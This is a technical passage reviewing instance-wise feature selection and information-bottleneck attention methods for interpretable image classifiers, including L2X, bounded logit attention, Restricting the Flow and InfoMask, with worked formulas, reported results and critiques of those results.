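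Post-hoc accuracy measures agreement with the classifier, while the 99.7% measures agreement with the correct labels. The difference is small because there are only two classes and few errors. Measured against the labels, the four-patch answers must be right between 95.5% and 96.1% of the time. Digits are also an easy case for removing patches. The background of an MNIST image is already zero, so a masked digit looks like a digit with some strokes missing, whereas a photograph with 45 black squares is unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

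L2X also worked well on text. For film reviews cut to 400 words, ten selected words were enough to reproduce a classifier's prediction over 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues then gave people only those ten words and asked whether the review was positive or negative. Their answers matched the classifier's prediction on 84.4% of the reviews, compared with 83.3% for people who read the full text.

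Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, also selected features for each image, but chose the set with the greatest causal effect on the classifier's output. Their measure of this effect equals a form of mutual information under certain assumptions. They report that the selections are sparser and cover the prominent objects in the scene.

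High post-hoc accuracy doesn't guarantee that the selected patches contain the evidence. The selector takes the whole image as input, and *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) found that it can encode the predicted class in its choice of patches.

### Bounded logit attention, step by step

A fixed $k$ suits digits, which are all about the same size, but a bird in a photograph may fill one location or thirty. *Bounded logit attention* (Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer, 2021) lets the number of selected locations vary, and selects them from the feature map just before pooling instead of from the input image. The image therefore passes through a backbone only once, whereas L2X needs one pass for the selector and another for the second network.

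Their module gives each location a raw score using a 1 × 1 convolution with a single filter $u$, which is just a weighted sum of the location's channels. It then cuts off everything above zero, applies a softmax, and pools the features with the resulting weights:

$$g(i) = u^\top f(i), \qquad \ell(i) = \min\big(g(i), 0\big), \qquad q(i) = \frac{e^{\theta \ell(i)}}{\sum_j e^{\theta \ell(j)}}, \qquad v = \sum_i q(i)\, f(i).$$

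The head classifies $v$. The method is named after logits, the numbers that go into a softmax. The factor $\theta$ sets how sharply the weights respond to the scores.

After training, the soft weights give way to a mask. A location stays if its logit is exactly zero, which means that its raw score was zero or higher, and the head receives the plain average of the locations that stay:

$$\delta(i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \ell(i) = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad v = \frac{\sum_i \delta(i)\, f(i)}{\sum_i \delta(i)}.$$

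Take four locations with raw scores 2.0, 0.3, −1.0 and −5.0:

| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.0 | 0.3 | −1.0 | −5.0 |
| Ordinary softmax, no bound | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Logit after the bound | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −5.0 |
| BLA weight, $\theta = 1$ | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| BLA weight, $\theta = 0.1$ | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
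| Mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight after training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Without the bound, the first location gets more than five times the weight of the second, and there is no natural threshold for choosing which locations to keep. Adding 10 to every score would leave an ordinary softmax unchanged, so a score of zero has no particular meaning. With the bound, every location scoring zero or higher gets the same weight, so zero becomes a meaningful threshold and training no longer rewards scoring one good location far above another. This matches the mask, which weights all kept locations equally.

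Locations with scores below zero can still carry substantial weight during training. With $\theta = 0.1$, the value used in the paper's experiments, the two removed locations in the example carry 43% of the weight. A location's score has to fall to about −50 before its weight drops below one hundredth of a kept location's. Baumhauer and colleagues call $\theta$ a temperature, but it multiplies the scores, while the temperature in Gumbel-softmax divides them. The value 0.1 therefore flattens the weights in BLA and sharpens them in L2X.

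If every raw score is negative, no logit is zero and the definition gives an empty mask. Baumhauer and colleagues don't discuss this case directly, but their account of a failed variant implies that the module then keeps the location with the highest logit.

Locations compete with each other only during training, through the softmax. Once training is over, a location stays or goes according to the sign of $u^\top f(i)$, whatever the other locations contain and whatever class the head predicts. Baumhauer and colleagues describe the weights as a kind of "objectness" score, and that seems right. If a photograph shows a dog beside a cat, the mask may well keep both, and it can't show which of them led to the answer "dog". With a linear head, the local scores $M_c(i)$ from class activation mapping fill this gap. The class score is exactly their average over the $m$ kept locations:

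$$S_c = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i:\, \delta(i) = 1} M_c(i).$$

The removed feature vectors do not reach the head, although the pixels beneath them can still influence the vectors that are kept. Baumhauer and colleagues claim that built-in explanations like theirs give true insight into "some aspects" of a model by construction. For BLA, that aspect is which feature vectors the head averaged.

### The threshold, and a factor that seems to be missing

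In a variant called BLA-T, Baumhauer and colleagues also cut off small weights during training, to put more pressure on the module to choose. They print the pooling formula as

$$v = \sum_i \mathbb{1}[q(i) > \gamma]\, f(i),$$

where the bracket is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold $\gamma$ and 0 otherwise. The default threshold is $1/n$ for $n$ locations, which is the average weight.

The formula can hardly be what they ran. It adds up the surviving vectors at full strength, so an image with 20 surviving locations would send the head a vector 20 times as large as their average. And the bracket is a jump, so the module would get no gradient, which is the problem that soft weights are there to solve. In one experiment they train the module with the threshold while the backbone and the head are both frozen. With the printed formula, nothing in that network could learn. The intended version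 is probably

$$v = \sum_i \mathbb{1}[q(i) > \gamma]\, q(i)\, f(i),$$

which is the earlier weighted sum without its smallest terms. The same formula appears unchanged in the version that Baumhauer and colleagues presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS conference in 2022.

In the example with four locations, the threshold is 0.25. At $\theta = 1$ it removes the third and fourth locations, just as the mask does. At $\theta = 0.1$ the third location remains, with a weight of 0.26, although the mask will remove it later. So the threshold reduces the difference between training and use but doesn't eliminate it.

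A threshold of exactly $1/n$ is also awkward when all weights are equal, because none exceeds it and the head receives nothing. Baumhauer and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.98/49 = 0.02 for photographs, just under the average weight of 0.0204, possibly for this reason.

### Two alternatives that failed

Baumhauer and colleagues also tried CBAM's sigmoid weights, which score each location independently between zero and one, but the maps were poorly focused. They attribute this to a lack of competition between locations. A sigmoid can give every location a high weight, whereas softmax weights must add up to one, so raising one lowers the rest. This negative result is useful for anyone who hopes to interpret CBAM's weights as a map, though they give no measurements for it.

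In their other attempt, Baumhauer and colleagues took the global vector, which summarises the whole image, from *Learn to Pay Attention*. They added it to each location's features before scoring, $g(i) = u^\top(f(i) + g)$, where the $g$ on the right is the global vector, and kept the bound. The logits fell to around −1,000 and the mask shrank to a single location. They suspect that the global vector allows the module to "cheat" by becoming very certain about which location to select.

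More specifically, the arithmetic suggests that training disabled the bound, and with it the ties that allow a mask to keep several locations. The global vector adds the same number to every location's score. This would cancel out in an ordinary softmax, but here it can push all scores far below zero, where $\min(x, 0)$ changes nothing. Subtracting 1,000 from the four scores in the example gives −998.0, −999.7, −1,001.0 and −1,005.0. The weights at $\theta = 1$ are then 0.81, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.001 again, as if there were no bound. The same could happen in the standard BLA module, since a component shared by all feature vectors could have the same effect.

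### BLA against L2X on digits and on cats and dogs

Baumhauer and colleagues built a network similar to Chen and colleagues' to distinguish the digits 3 and 8, and trained it from scratch 20 times with the BLA module and 20 times without it. Average accuracy was 99.3% with BLA and 99.4% without, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.26$). They compare this with L2X's drop from 99.7% to 95.8%.

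| Method on digits 3 and 8 | Whole image | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, four patches | 99.7% | 95.8% (agreement with the classifier) |
| BLA | 99.4% | 99.3% |

The comparison makes BLA look better than it should. Chen and colleagues measured a finished classifier that had never trained on masked images, while BLA's classifier trained together with its module. L2X also leaves the classifier only four patches, containing 8% of the pixels, whereas BLA removes feature vectors. The filter sizes that Baumhauer and colleagues list give each vector a receptive field 32 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole digit, so a single vector near the middle could be enough to recognise the digit.

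Their second experiment tested L2X on photographs of cats and dogs, 18,609 for training and 4,653 for validation. The selector and the second network both used an EfficientNet-B0 backbone, pretrained on ImageNet and frozen. The selector kept 8 of 49 patches, each 32 × 32 pixels. After three passes over the data, accuracy was 96% with soft weights and 50% with the actual masks, which is no better than guessing. The masks didn't seem to mark anything meaningful.

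The gap shows how badly a method can fail when it trains on soft weights and then switches to a mask. During training, soft weights leave every patch at least faintly visible, so the second network can learn to classify without help from the selector.

Baumhauer and colleagues take the failure as evidence that L2X is hard to scale to deep networks, but their setup made the task harder than necessary. Their backbone had been trained on complete photographs, not on images that are five sixths black, and because it was frozen, it couldn't adapt. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, trained their second network on masked digits. Baumhauer and colleagues made three passes over the data with one choice of $k$, which isn't enough to tell whether a version with a trainable backbone would work.

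### Accuracy with a pretrained backbone

The main experiments make a fairer comparison. Baumhauer and colleagues used the same frozen EfficientNet-B0 for every method and applied L2X's selection to the feature map instead of the image, in a version they call L2X-F. To the cats and dogs they added Stanford Dogs, with 120 breeds, and Caltech Birds, with 200 species. They first trained an ordinary head on average-pooled features. Then they inserted a module and trained it together with that head, or in the case of BLA-PH trained only the module. Each figure is the average of 20 runs, measured with the final masks:

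| Validation accuracy | No module | L2X-F | BLA | BLA-T | BLA-PH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 99.12% | 97.67% | 99.02% | 99.05% | 99.02% |
| Stanford Dogs | 83.57% | 77.30% | 82.34% | 82.69% | 82.65% |
| Caltech Birds | 67.94% | 64.51% | 67.22% | 68.01% | 66.50% |

L2X-F no longer collapses, but its accuracy is up to 6.3 percentage points lower than the plain network's. BLA's accuracy is at most 1.2 points lower. With the threshold, the gap shrinks to 0.9 points on Stanford Dogs, or about 76 of 8,580 validation images, and is no longer statistically significant on the bird images.

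The baseline got less training than the networks with a module. Its plain head trained for two passes on cats and dogs and five on the other datasets. The networks with a module started from that trained head and trained for the same number of passes again. Giving the plain head those extra passes too would have shown whether they offset part of the accuracy lost by adding the module.

Accuracy counts only whether the top class is right. The cross-entropy loss also depends on how much probability the network gives to the correct class, and here the cost is much larger:

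| Validation loss | No module | L2X-F | BLA | BLA-T | BLA-PH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.024 | 0.080 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.056 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.531 | 1.404 | 0.836 | 1.132 | 1.065 |
| Caltech Birds | 1.299 | 2.324 | 1.781 | 2.151 | 2.171 |

On Stanford Dogs, a loss of 0.531 corresponds to a typical probability of 59% for the correct breed (the geometric mean over all images), and BLA-T's loss of 1.132 corresponds to 32%. On the birds, BLA-T matches the plain network's accuracy, but the typical probability of the correct species falls from 27% to 12%. Anyone who uses the classifier's probabilities, for instance to send uncertain cases to a person, would notice this drop.

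Baumhauer and colleagues call the rise in loss from BLA to BLA-T curious and don't explain it. One likely cause is that a mask makes the class scores more extreme. In the earlier example of a "hen" whose evidence lies in a single location, a mask that keeps only that location raises the class score from 2 to 98. Large scores turn into probabilities close to zero or one, and a confident wrong answer adds a lot to the loss. The head can't learn to compensate fully, because it trains on soft weights that spread the features more evenly. Rescaling the scores after training might undo much of the rise without changing any image's top class.

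The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because Baumhauer and colleagues didn't report the average mask size. A module that keeps 40 of 49 locations should classify about as well as average pooling, but its map would explain very little. They also didn't test how far accuracy falls with masks taken from other photographs. With receptive fields this wide, those masks could plausibly work nearly as well, which would mean that the choice of locations has little effect on the head's output.

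They also ran BLA once on ImageNet, with two passes of training per network:

| ImageNet, one run each | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No module | 46.9% |
| BLA | 45.8% |
| BLA-T | 52.5% |

BLA-T beats its baseline here by 5.6 points, but the baseline is very weak. Even the older ResNet-50 that comes with PyTorch reaches 76.1%, and this EfficientNet backbone had already been pretrained on ImageNet. The heads were evidently far from fully trained, so their accuracy depends largely on how fast they learn. The run therefore shows that BLA can be trained on a thousand classes, but provides little evidence of how it affects accuracy at that scale.

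### Adding the module to a finished classifier

BLA-PH (PH for post hoc) leaves the backbone and the head unchanged and trains only the filter $u$, which has one number per channel. Its accuracy is within 0.05 points of BLA-T's on cats and dogs and on Stanford Dogs. On the birds it is 1.5 points lower. Baumhauer and colleagues count this as no significant difference, but that is because accuracy varies widely between runs. The standard error of 0.62 points over 20 runs implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so one run may be several points worse than another. It would be wise to train the module several times when adding it to an already trained bird classifier.

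If the prediction comes from the masked features, the mask is part of the decision, and the classifier has changed to that extent. Baumhauer and colleagues suggest that one could instead keep the original prediction, made by averaging all 49 locations, and show the mask beside it. The mask is then a post hoc explanation, because the head also used the locations that the mask leaves out.

To find out whether such a mask would still be informative, Baumhauer and colleagues compared it with LIME, a post hoc method from 2016. LIME covers random parts of an image many times, records the predictions, and fits a linear model that gives each part an importance score. They computed LIME scores for the plain network on a 7 × 7 grid of patches, with 1,000 random patterns per image, and measured the rank correlation of these scores with BLA-T's soft weights and with CAM, which is equivalent to Grad-CAM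 here.

| Rank correlation with LIME | CAM | BLA-T |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Caltech Birds | 0.08 | 0.37 |

BLA-T does best on two of the three data sets, by a wide margin on the birds. Its moderate correlations suggest that a location on the map roughly corresponds to the patch of pixels beneath it, but they are low enough to allow considerable disagreement about which patches matter. Part of this disagreement comes from BLA's design, because BLA gives all the locations it keeps the same weight and so can't rank them, while LIME can.

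Baumhauer and colleagues conclude that BLA is about as faithful as CAM on the first two data sets and considerably more so on the birds. This conclusion assumes that LIME's explanations are correct. CAM's 0.08 is a reason for caution, since CAM adds up exactly to the class score and also did poorly when Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches. BLA-T's weights come from a network with a retrained head, so the test compares explanations of two slightly different classifiers.

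### What people preferred

Baumhauer and colleagues finally asked 62 unpaid volunteers to compare maps. Each question showed a photograph, the predicted class and two maps in random order. The text said that two systems had been trained on the task and based their decisions on the marked parts, and asked which system behaved more reasonably. "Equally reasonable" was also a possible answer. Each volunteer answered 12 questions for each comparison, four per data set, which makes 744 answers per row:

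| BLA-T compared with | Preferred BLA-T | Preferred the other | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM or Grad-CAM | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| L2X-F | 53% | 22% | 24% |
| BLA-T mask from another photograph | 79% | 6% | 13% |

The last row is a sensible sanity check, showing that the masks follow the content of the photograph and don't just mark the centre. But any method that finds animals would pass it, even one with no connection to the classifier.

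Baumhauer and colleagues call the volunteers' preference for BLA over Grad-CAM strong evidence that BLA will be a useful tool. The preference is clear, but it is evidence that BLA's explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful, because the volunteers could not know what either classifier had used. A mask that covers the dog in a picture looks like a good reason whether or not the classifier used the dog, and a faithful map that marked the background would presumably have lost most of the votes.

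The wording of the question makes this worse. Volunteers had to compare the behaviour of two systems, not the quality of two explanations, so a volunteer who answered correctly would prefer the map of the better-behaved classifier even if the other map described its own classifier more accurately.

Grad-CAM received only 14% of the votes, against 6% for a mask from the wrong photograph. It locates objects reasonably well in other tests, so the way the maps look may have affected the votes. BLA-T marks a set of whole locations at equal strength, while Grad-CAM produces a graded heatmap that often peaks on a small part of the animal, such as the head. People may prefer to see the entire animal covered. Having both methods mark the same number of locations at the same strength would have separated the effect of the regions chosen from the effect of how they were displayed.

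Chen and colleagues' test with film reviews was harder for participants, who had to infer the verdict from the selected words alone. In an equivalent test for images, people would see only the kept patches and guess the classifier's answer, including on images it got wrong. A mask that covers the animal well would count as a success only if it also helped people predict those mistakes.

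## Limiting how much information passes, from 2019

BLA's mask either passes a location's whole feature vector to the head or blocks it. Several designs published since 2019 instead limit how much information gets through, and some measure it in bits for each location.

### Mutual information and the weight β

L2X selects patches by mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another. For features $Z$ and a class label $Y$, it is

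$$I(Z;Y) = \sum_{z,y} p(z,y)\, \log_2 \frac{p(z,y)}{p(z)\,p(y)}.$$

If the features and the label are independent, $p(z,y)$ equals $p(z)\,p(y)$, so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. If the label is one of ten equally common digits and the features determine which one it is, the total is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. For a thousand equally common classes, it is about 10 bits. Papers that use the natural logarithm give the total in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

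A photograph contains far more than 10 bits, and most of them have nothing to do with its class. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, asks for features $Z$ that keep what is relevant to the label and drop the rest of the image $X$:

$$\max\ I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X).$$

The weight $\beta$ sets the penalty for each bit of information the features keep about the image. A bit is worth keeping only if it adds at least $\beta$ bits of information about the label. At $\beta = 0$ there is no penalty. At $\beta = 1$ or above, there is nothing to gain from passing information, because features computed from the image can't contain more information about the label than they do about the image. Some papers attach $\beta$ to the other term, so that a large value means little compression.

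Neither term is easy to compute for a deep network. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced both with bounds that gradient descent can optimize. The ordinary classification loss replaces the first term. For the second, the network maps each image to a normal distribution instead of a fixed vector and draws $Z$ from it. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between this distribution and a fixed standard normal one. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. If every image produced the standard normal distribution, $Z$ would contain no information about the image. The average penalty is never smaller than the mutual information between $Z$ and the image.

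On MNIST's handwritten digits, the method lowered a small network's error from 1.38% to 1.13% at $\beta = 0.001$, so limiting information doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The best results came with roughly 10 to 100 bits per image. Error rose steeply once $\beta$ passed about 0.01. Alemi and colleagues explain that fewer than 3.3 bits then got through, which is too few to tell ten digits apart.

### Why the limit needs noise

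Multiplying a feature by a small number doesn't remove information. If an attention weight of 0.01 turns a background feature of 3.0 into 0.03, a later layer can multiply by 100 and recover 3.0. Mutual information doesn't change under reversible rescaling, so a weight of 0.01 lets through as much information as a weight of 1, and only a weight of zero removes it.

A location with a small attention weight can still affect the prediction. When a linear head directly follows the weighted sum, a small weight reduces the location's contribution to the class score, and the head can't scale up one location without the others. But when convolutional layers follow the module and train together with it, they can learn to amplify weak features, and the attention map wouldn't show the amplification.

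Noise can't be undone in this way. If the layer receives 0.03 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, multiplying by 100 gives 3.0 plus noise with a standard deviation of 100. The signal is as hard to make out as before. Suppose a module mixes a feature $R$ with noise $\varepsilon$ in the proportion $\lambda$ to $1-\lambda$, and both follow the same normal distribution. The mixture then carries

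$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda)^2}\right)$$

bits about the feature:

| Share of signal, $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits that get through | 0 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 7.2 |

### Restricting the Flow: counting bits in a finished classifier

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, use such a mixture to explain a classifier that someone has already trained. In ResNet-50 they insert it after the second stage, where the feature map has 28 × 28 locations and 512 channels, or 401,408 features in total. They first estimate each feature's mean $\mu_R$ and variance $\sigma_R^2$ from data, then replace the features with

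$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_R, \sigma_R^2).$$

Each feature has its own $\lambda$ between zero and one. At $\lambda = 1$ the feature passes unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0$ the later layers receive only noise with that feature's usual mean and variance. This noise is probably closer to their training inputs than zeros would be.

The next step is to count what gets through. For each feature, the method computes the KL divergence between the mixture and pure noise. If $r$ is the feature's distance from its mean in standard deviations, this works out as

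$$\mathrm{KL} = -\ln(1-\lambda) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 r^2 - 1\right].$$

Adding up the information passed by the 512 channels gives one total per location, and enlarging these totals to the size of the image gives the map. The calculation treats the features as independent, which they aren't, but on average this can only make the totals too high, so a location with a total of zero passes no information.

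Schulz and colleagues find the values of $\lambda$ in two ways, both of which minimise the classification loss plus $\beta$ times the total count. Because the count covers so many features, they state $\beta$ as a multiple of $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of features.

The per-image version starts with $\lambda = 0.993$ everywhere, so the noise has almost no effect, and then takes ten optimisation steps. Each step uses ten copies with different noise, so a map requires about 100 passes through the network. Blurring $\lambda$ slightly prevents a grid pattern that the network's strides would produce.

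The readout version trains a small second network on the ImageNet training images to predict $\lambda$ from the classifier's feature maps at several depths. Making a map for a new image then takes one pass through the classifier and one through the small network.

In both versions, the deployed classifier's weights stay frozen, and its predictions for users come from an ordinary pass without noise. The map is therefore a post hoc explanation, even though a bottleneck produced it. It guarantees only that the classifier can reach the target class without the locations that score zero. Schulz and colleagues point out that the classifier may still use those locations when there is no noise. If a photograph shows two dogs, for example, the fit may discard one because the other is enough, while the ordinary prediction uses both.

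### What the noise does to accuracy

Schulz and colleagues list ResNet-50's accuracy with the noise switched on. Information is their count divided by the number of features.

| $\beta$ | Per image: information | Per image: accuracy | Readout: information | Readout: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | – | 76.0% | – | 76.0% |
| $0.1/k$ | 0.525 | 96.3% | 0.628 | 75.6% |
| $1/k$ | 0.248 | 100.0% | 0.222 | 73.5% |
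| $10/k$ | 0.098 | 98.4% | 0.079 | 66.0% |
| $100/k$ | 0.019 | 42.7% | 0.023 | 30.2% |

Fitting the noise to each image raised accuracy from 76.0% to 98.4% because the fit uses the correct label. The fitted noise turned most of the network's wrong answers into right ones, which Schulz and colleagues describe as suppressing negative evidence. But for an image that the classifier got wrong, the resulting map shows what could support the correct class rather than why the classifier chose another. Fitting the noise to the predicted class would avoid this problem.

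The readout network doesn't receive the label, so its figures are a better guide to how much accuracy a permanent limit would lose. At $10/k$, the setting Schulz and colleagues use for their map tests, accuracy falls by 10 points. This may overstate the loss, because the layers after the noise were never trained with it. The same mismatch is a reason to be careful with the maps. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) objects that post hoc bottlenecks examine a network under disturbances that weren't present in training, which raises doubts about faithfulness.

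The absolute scale is less certain than the paper suggests. At the starting value of $\lambda$, the KL formula gives an average of 5.0 nats per feature, but Schulz and colleagues list 2.50. Noise with a variance of $1-\lambda$ instead of $(1-\lambda)^2$ would give exactly 2.50, so the software may have used the wrong variance. This error would leave locations with a count of zero unchanged, but it would affect comparisons in bits, which Schulz and colleagues present as an advantage over other methods.

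### How the maps compare with Grad-CAM

The clearest advantage is in finding objects. Schulz and colleagues tested this on 11,849 ImageNet validation images where the box around the object covers less than a third of the picture. For a box of $n$ pixels, they measured what share of the $n$ highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. On ResNet-50, the per-image map scored 0.620, the readout map 0.484 and Grad-CAM 0.465, while a random map would score 0.167.

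Their other main test covers the image tile by tile, starting once with the most important tile and once with the least important, and measures the area between the two resulting curves of class probability. With tiles of 8 × 8 pixels on ResNet-50, the per-image map scored 0.572 and Grad-CAM 0.536. A variant that combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation scored 0.565, but with larger tiles it beat the per-image map by 0.577 to 0.571. Schulz and colleagues tuned their own settings on this test and took the rival methods' settings from the original papers, so their small leads are weak evidence that their method is better.

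They also ran the weight randomisation test, starting from the last layer. Randomising only that layer lowered the similarity between the old and new per-image maps by about 0.4, on a scale where identical maps score 1.

### InfoMask: a noisy mask for chest X-rays

Other designs keep the limit in place during prediction. In *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019) combine an information penalty with binary masks, so that removed pixels pass nothing on. They note, however, that the mask itself can encode the class. In *InfoMask*, Asgari Taghanaki, Havaei and colleagues (2019) combine noise with a threshold to locate pneumonia in chest X-rays.

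Their network computes an attention map, and from it a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every position. It then draws a random value for each position, squashes it with a sigmoid, subtracts a threshold $\tau$ and cuts off anything below zero:

$$z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad M = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} - \tau\right).$$

The classification layers take this masked map as input. The loss includes the KL divergence between each position's distribution and a standard normal one, so a position that differs from pure noise increases the loss unless it improves the classification enough to offset the penalty. The paper calls the mask binary, but the formula produces zeros below the threshold and graded values above it.

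Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used 20,547 images from the ChestX-ray8 collection for training and 2,569 for testing, with only the labels "pneumonia" and "normal" in the training loss. They compared the marked areas with boxes drawn around the disease:

| Method | Marked area inside the box | Box area missed | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, same small network | 12% | 20% | 82.2% | 0.833 |
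| Mask without the KL penalty | 19% | 81% | 82.4% | 0.838 |
| Mask with a penalty on its size | 11% | 99% | 81.7% | 0.831 |
| Grad-CAM, CheXNet | 34% | 71% | 84.0% | 0.864 |
| InfoMask | 44% | 80% | 82.5% | 0.825 |

AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. CheXNet is an existing chest X-ray classifier with ten times as many parameters.

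The row without the KL penalty is the best matched baseline because it isolates the effect of limiting information. The limit more than doubled the share of the marked area that lay inside the box, from 19% to 44%. Accuracy changed by only about three test images, but AUC fell by 0.012. InfoMask also missed 80% of the boxed area, so its map is better for locating part of the disease than for outlining it. Grad-CAM on the same network missed only 20% because it marked much more of the image.

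The claim that the method needs no bounding boxes is true only of the training loss. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues chose each method's threshold, and when to stop training, by how well the maps matched boxes on validation images. They didn't test whether the marked regions determined the prediction.

### Variational attention with rounded weights

Lai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Information Bottleneck Approach to Spatial Attention Learning*, set out to improve accuracy and interpretability at once, with ordinary photographs. Their VGG version for small images works in four steps:

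1. The first three blocks of VGG compute a feature map, and a 3 × 3 convolution with a sigmoid gives each location a mean attention weight. Another small convolution gives the weight a standard deviation, and the network draws the actual weight at random. This makes the map "variational".
2. The network rounds each weight to the nearest of 20 anchor values. These start evenly spaced between zero and one and change during training. Training handles the rounding with a straight-through gradient, as in the Gumbel-softmax variant. Two extra loss terms pull the anchors and the weights towards each other.
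3. The weighted features go through the rest of VGG and a fully connected layer, which turns the whole image into a normal distribution over 256 numbers. The network draws a vector $z$ from it.
4. A small head classifies $z$.

The KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.01$, applies only to $z$. It limits the total information that reaches the head but, unlike the bottleneck of Schulz and colleagues, doesn't count information by location. The loss doesn't penalize a high attention weight on the background, and a low weight again only scales the features, which later convolutions could reverse. Rounding to 20 anchors limits the map to at most 4.3 bits per location, but it doesn't limit the features that the map multiplies unless one of the learned anchors ends up at exactly zero.

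Lai and colleagues report these top-1 errors on CIFAR and on photographs of 200 bird species:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, figures from earlier papers | 7.77% | 30.62% | 34.64% |
| VGG with the bottleneck on $z$, no attention | 4.64% | 22.88% | 23.94% |
| VGG with bottleneck and attention | 4.28% | 21.56% | 23.73% |
| The same with rounded weights | 4.10% | 20.87% | 21.83% |
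| Wide ResNet, figures from earlier papers | 4.00% | 19.25% | 26.50% |
| Wide ResNet with bottleneck and attention | 3.60% | 17.82% | 17.26% |
| The same with rounded weights | 3.43% | 17.64% | 15.50% |

They describe the drop in error from 7.77% to 4.28% on CIFAR-10 as an improvement over VGG, but the plain VGG figure comes from another paper with a different training recipe. The second row, a model they trained themselves without an attention map, is much closer to a matched baseline and already accounts for nine tenths of that drop. Adding attention lowers the error by 0.36 points on CIFAR-10, 1.32 on CIFAR-100 and 0.21 on the birds, and rounding lowers it by another 0.18, 0.69 and 1.90. The Wide ResNet has no such baseline, so its 11-point gain on the birds could come largely from the training recipe.

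Lai and colleagues tested whether the map stays the same when the prediction does. They covered part of each image with a coloured block or a piece of another picture, kept the cases where the predicted class didn't change, and counted how often the old and new maps were similar. On CIFAR-10 with a coloured block of 8 × 8 pixels, their VGG version without rounding scored 99.7%, against 79.6% for the attention module of Jetley and colleagues. They say their maps do consistently better for every block size, but by their own figures, their Wide ResNet versions scored 6.7% and 4.6% with 16 × 16 blocks, while the Attention Branch Network scored 13.2%.

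Consistency is a poor measure of faithfulness because a map that never changed would score 100%. A faithful map should change if a block covers the dog's head and the classifier still predicts "dog" because of the tail.

### A driving network with vague attention

Ordinary soft attention can also be too diffuse to be a useful explanation. *Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) added it to ChauffeurNet, a network that plans a car's path from a drawn overhead view of roads, traffic lights and other vehicles. The resulting attention maps were "vague and verbose", marking nearly everything that might matter, and the predicted paths became less accurate.

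Kim and Bansal then pooled the weighted features into a single vector before the path planner. The maps became much sparser and the paths slightly more accurate than those of the original network. The bottleneck is a vector too small to hold the whole scene, with no noise or count of bits. Passing everything through it had led either to dense maps or to worse driving, so they gave the planner the road layout and other dense inputs through a separate branch. The map therefore covers only the information that passes through the vector. This arrangement would be hard to use in a network that works from a camera picture, because roads and cars occupy neighbouring pixels of the same image.

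### Accuracy against information in a vision transformer

Murphy measured the trade-off between accuracy and information across its whole range, using a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, here a 14 × 14 grid of patches of 16 × 16 pixels each, and keeps a separate feature vector for each patch. Patches exchange information only through self-attention.

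The network, ViT-Tiny, has 12 blocks, each with three attention heads that gather information from other patches. Murphy put a bottleneck after each of the 36 heads. The bottleneck turns the head's message for a patch into a normal distribution, draws a random value from it, and decodes that value into the update that the patch receives. The loss adds $\beta$ times the KL divergence of each such distribution from a standard normal distribution, summed over all patches and attention heads. Each value of $\beta$ needs its own network, which Murphy trained for 1,000 passes over a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

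| Information through attention | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, attention removed | 69.2% |
| About 0.1 nats per patch | 1 to 2 points higher |
| About 1 nat per patch | About 2 points higher again |
| Bottlenecks in place, no penalty ($\beta = 0$) | Within about 1 point of the unmodified network |
| Unmodified network | 78.2% |

The first and last figures are averages over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With 196 patches, 0.1 nats per patch is about 28 bits for the whole image, and 1 nat per patch is about 280. Over much of the range, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the information, so each further point requires several times as much information. At two points per tenfold increase, closing the remaining gap of about five points would take a few hundred times as much. The bottleneck also lowers accuracy by up to one point even when information is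 unrestricted, presumably because encoding and decoding lose something.

The limit applies to the information passed between patches, not to what each patch contributes to the decision. So Murphy's maps of nats per patch show which parts of an image needed context from elsewhere, rather than where the evidence for the class is.

The network without attention is more interesting for that purpose. It averages the patch vectors before a linear head, so the class score is an average of patch scores, each of which depends only on that patch's own pixels and its position. This average is exact down to the pixels of each patch, unlike the sum in class activation mapping, but the network loses 9 points of accuracy. The top-scoring classes of individual patches also vary much more, and are often spread over the equivalent of more than 50 of the 100 classes.

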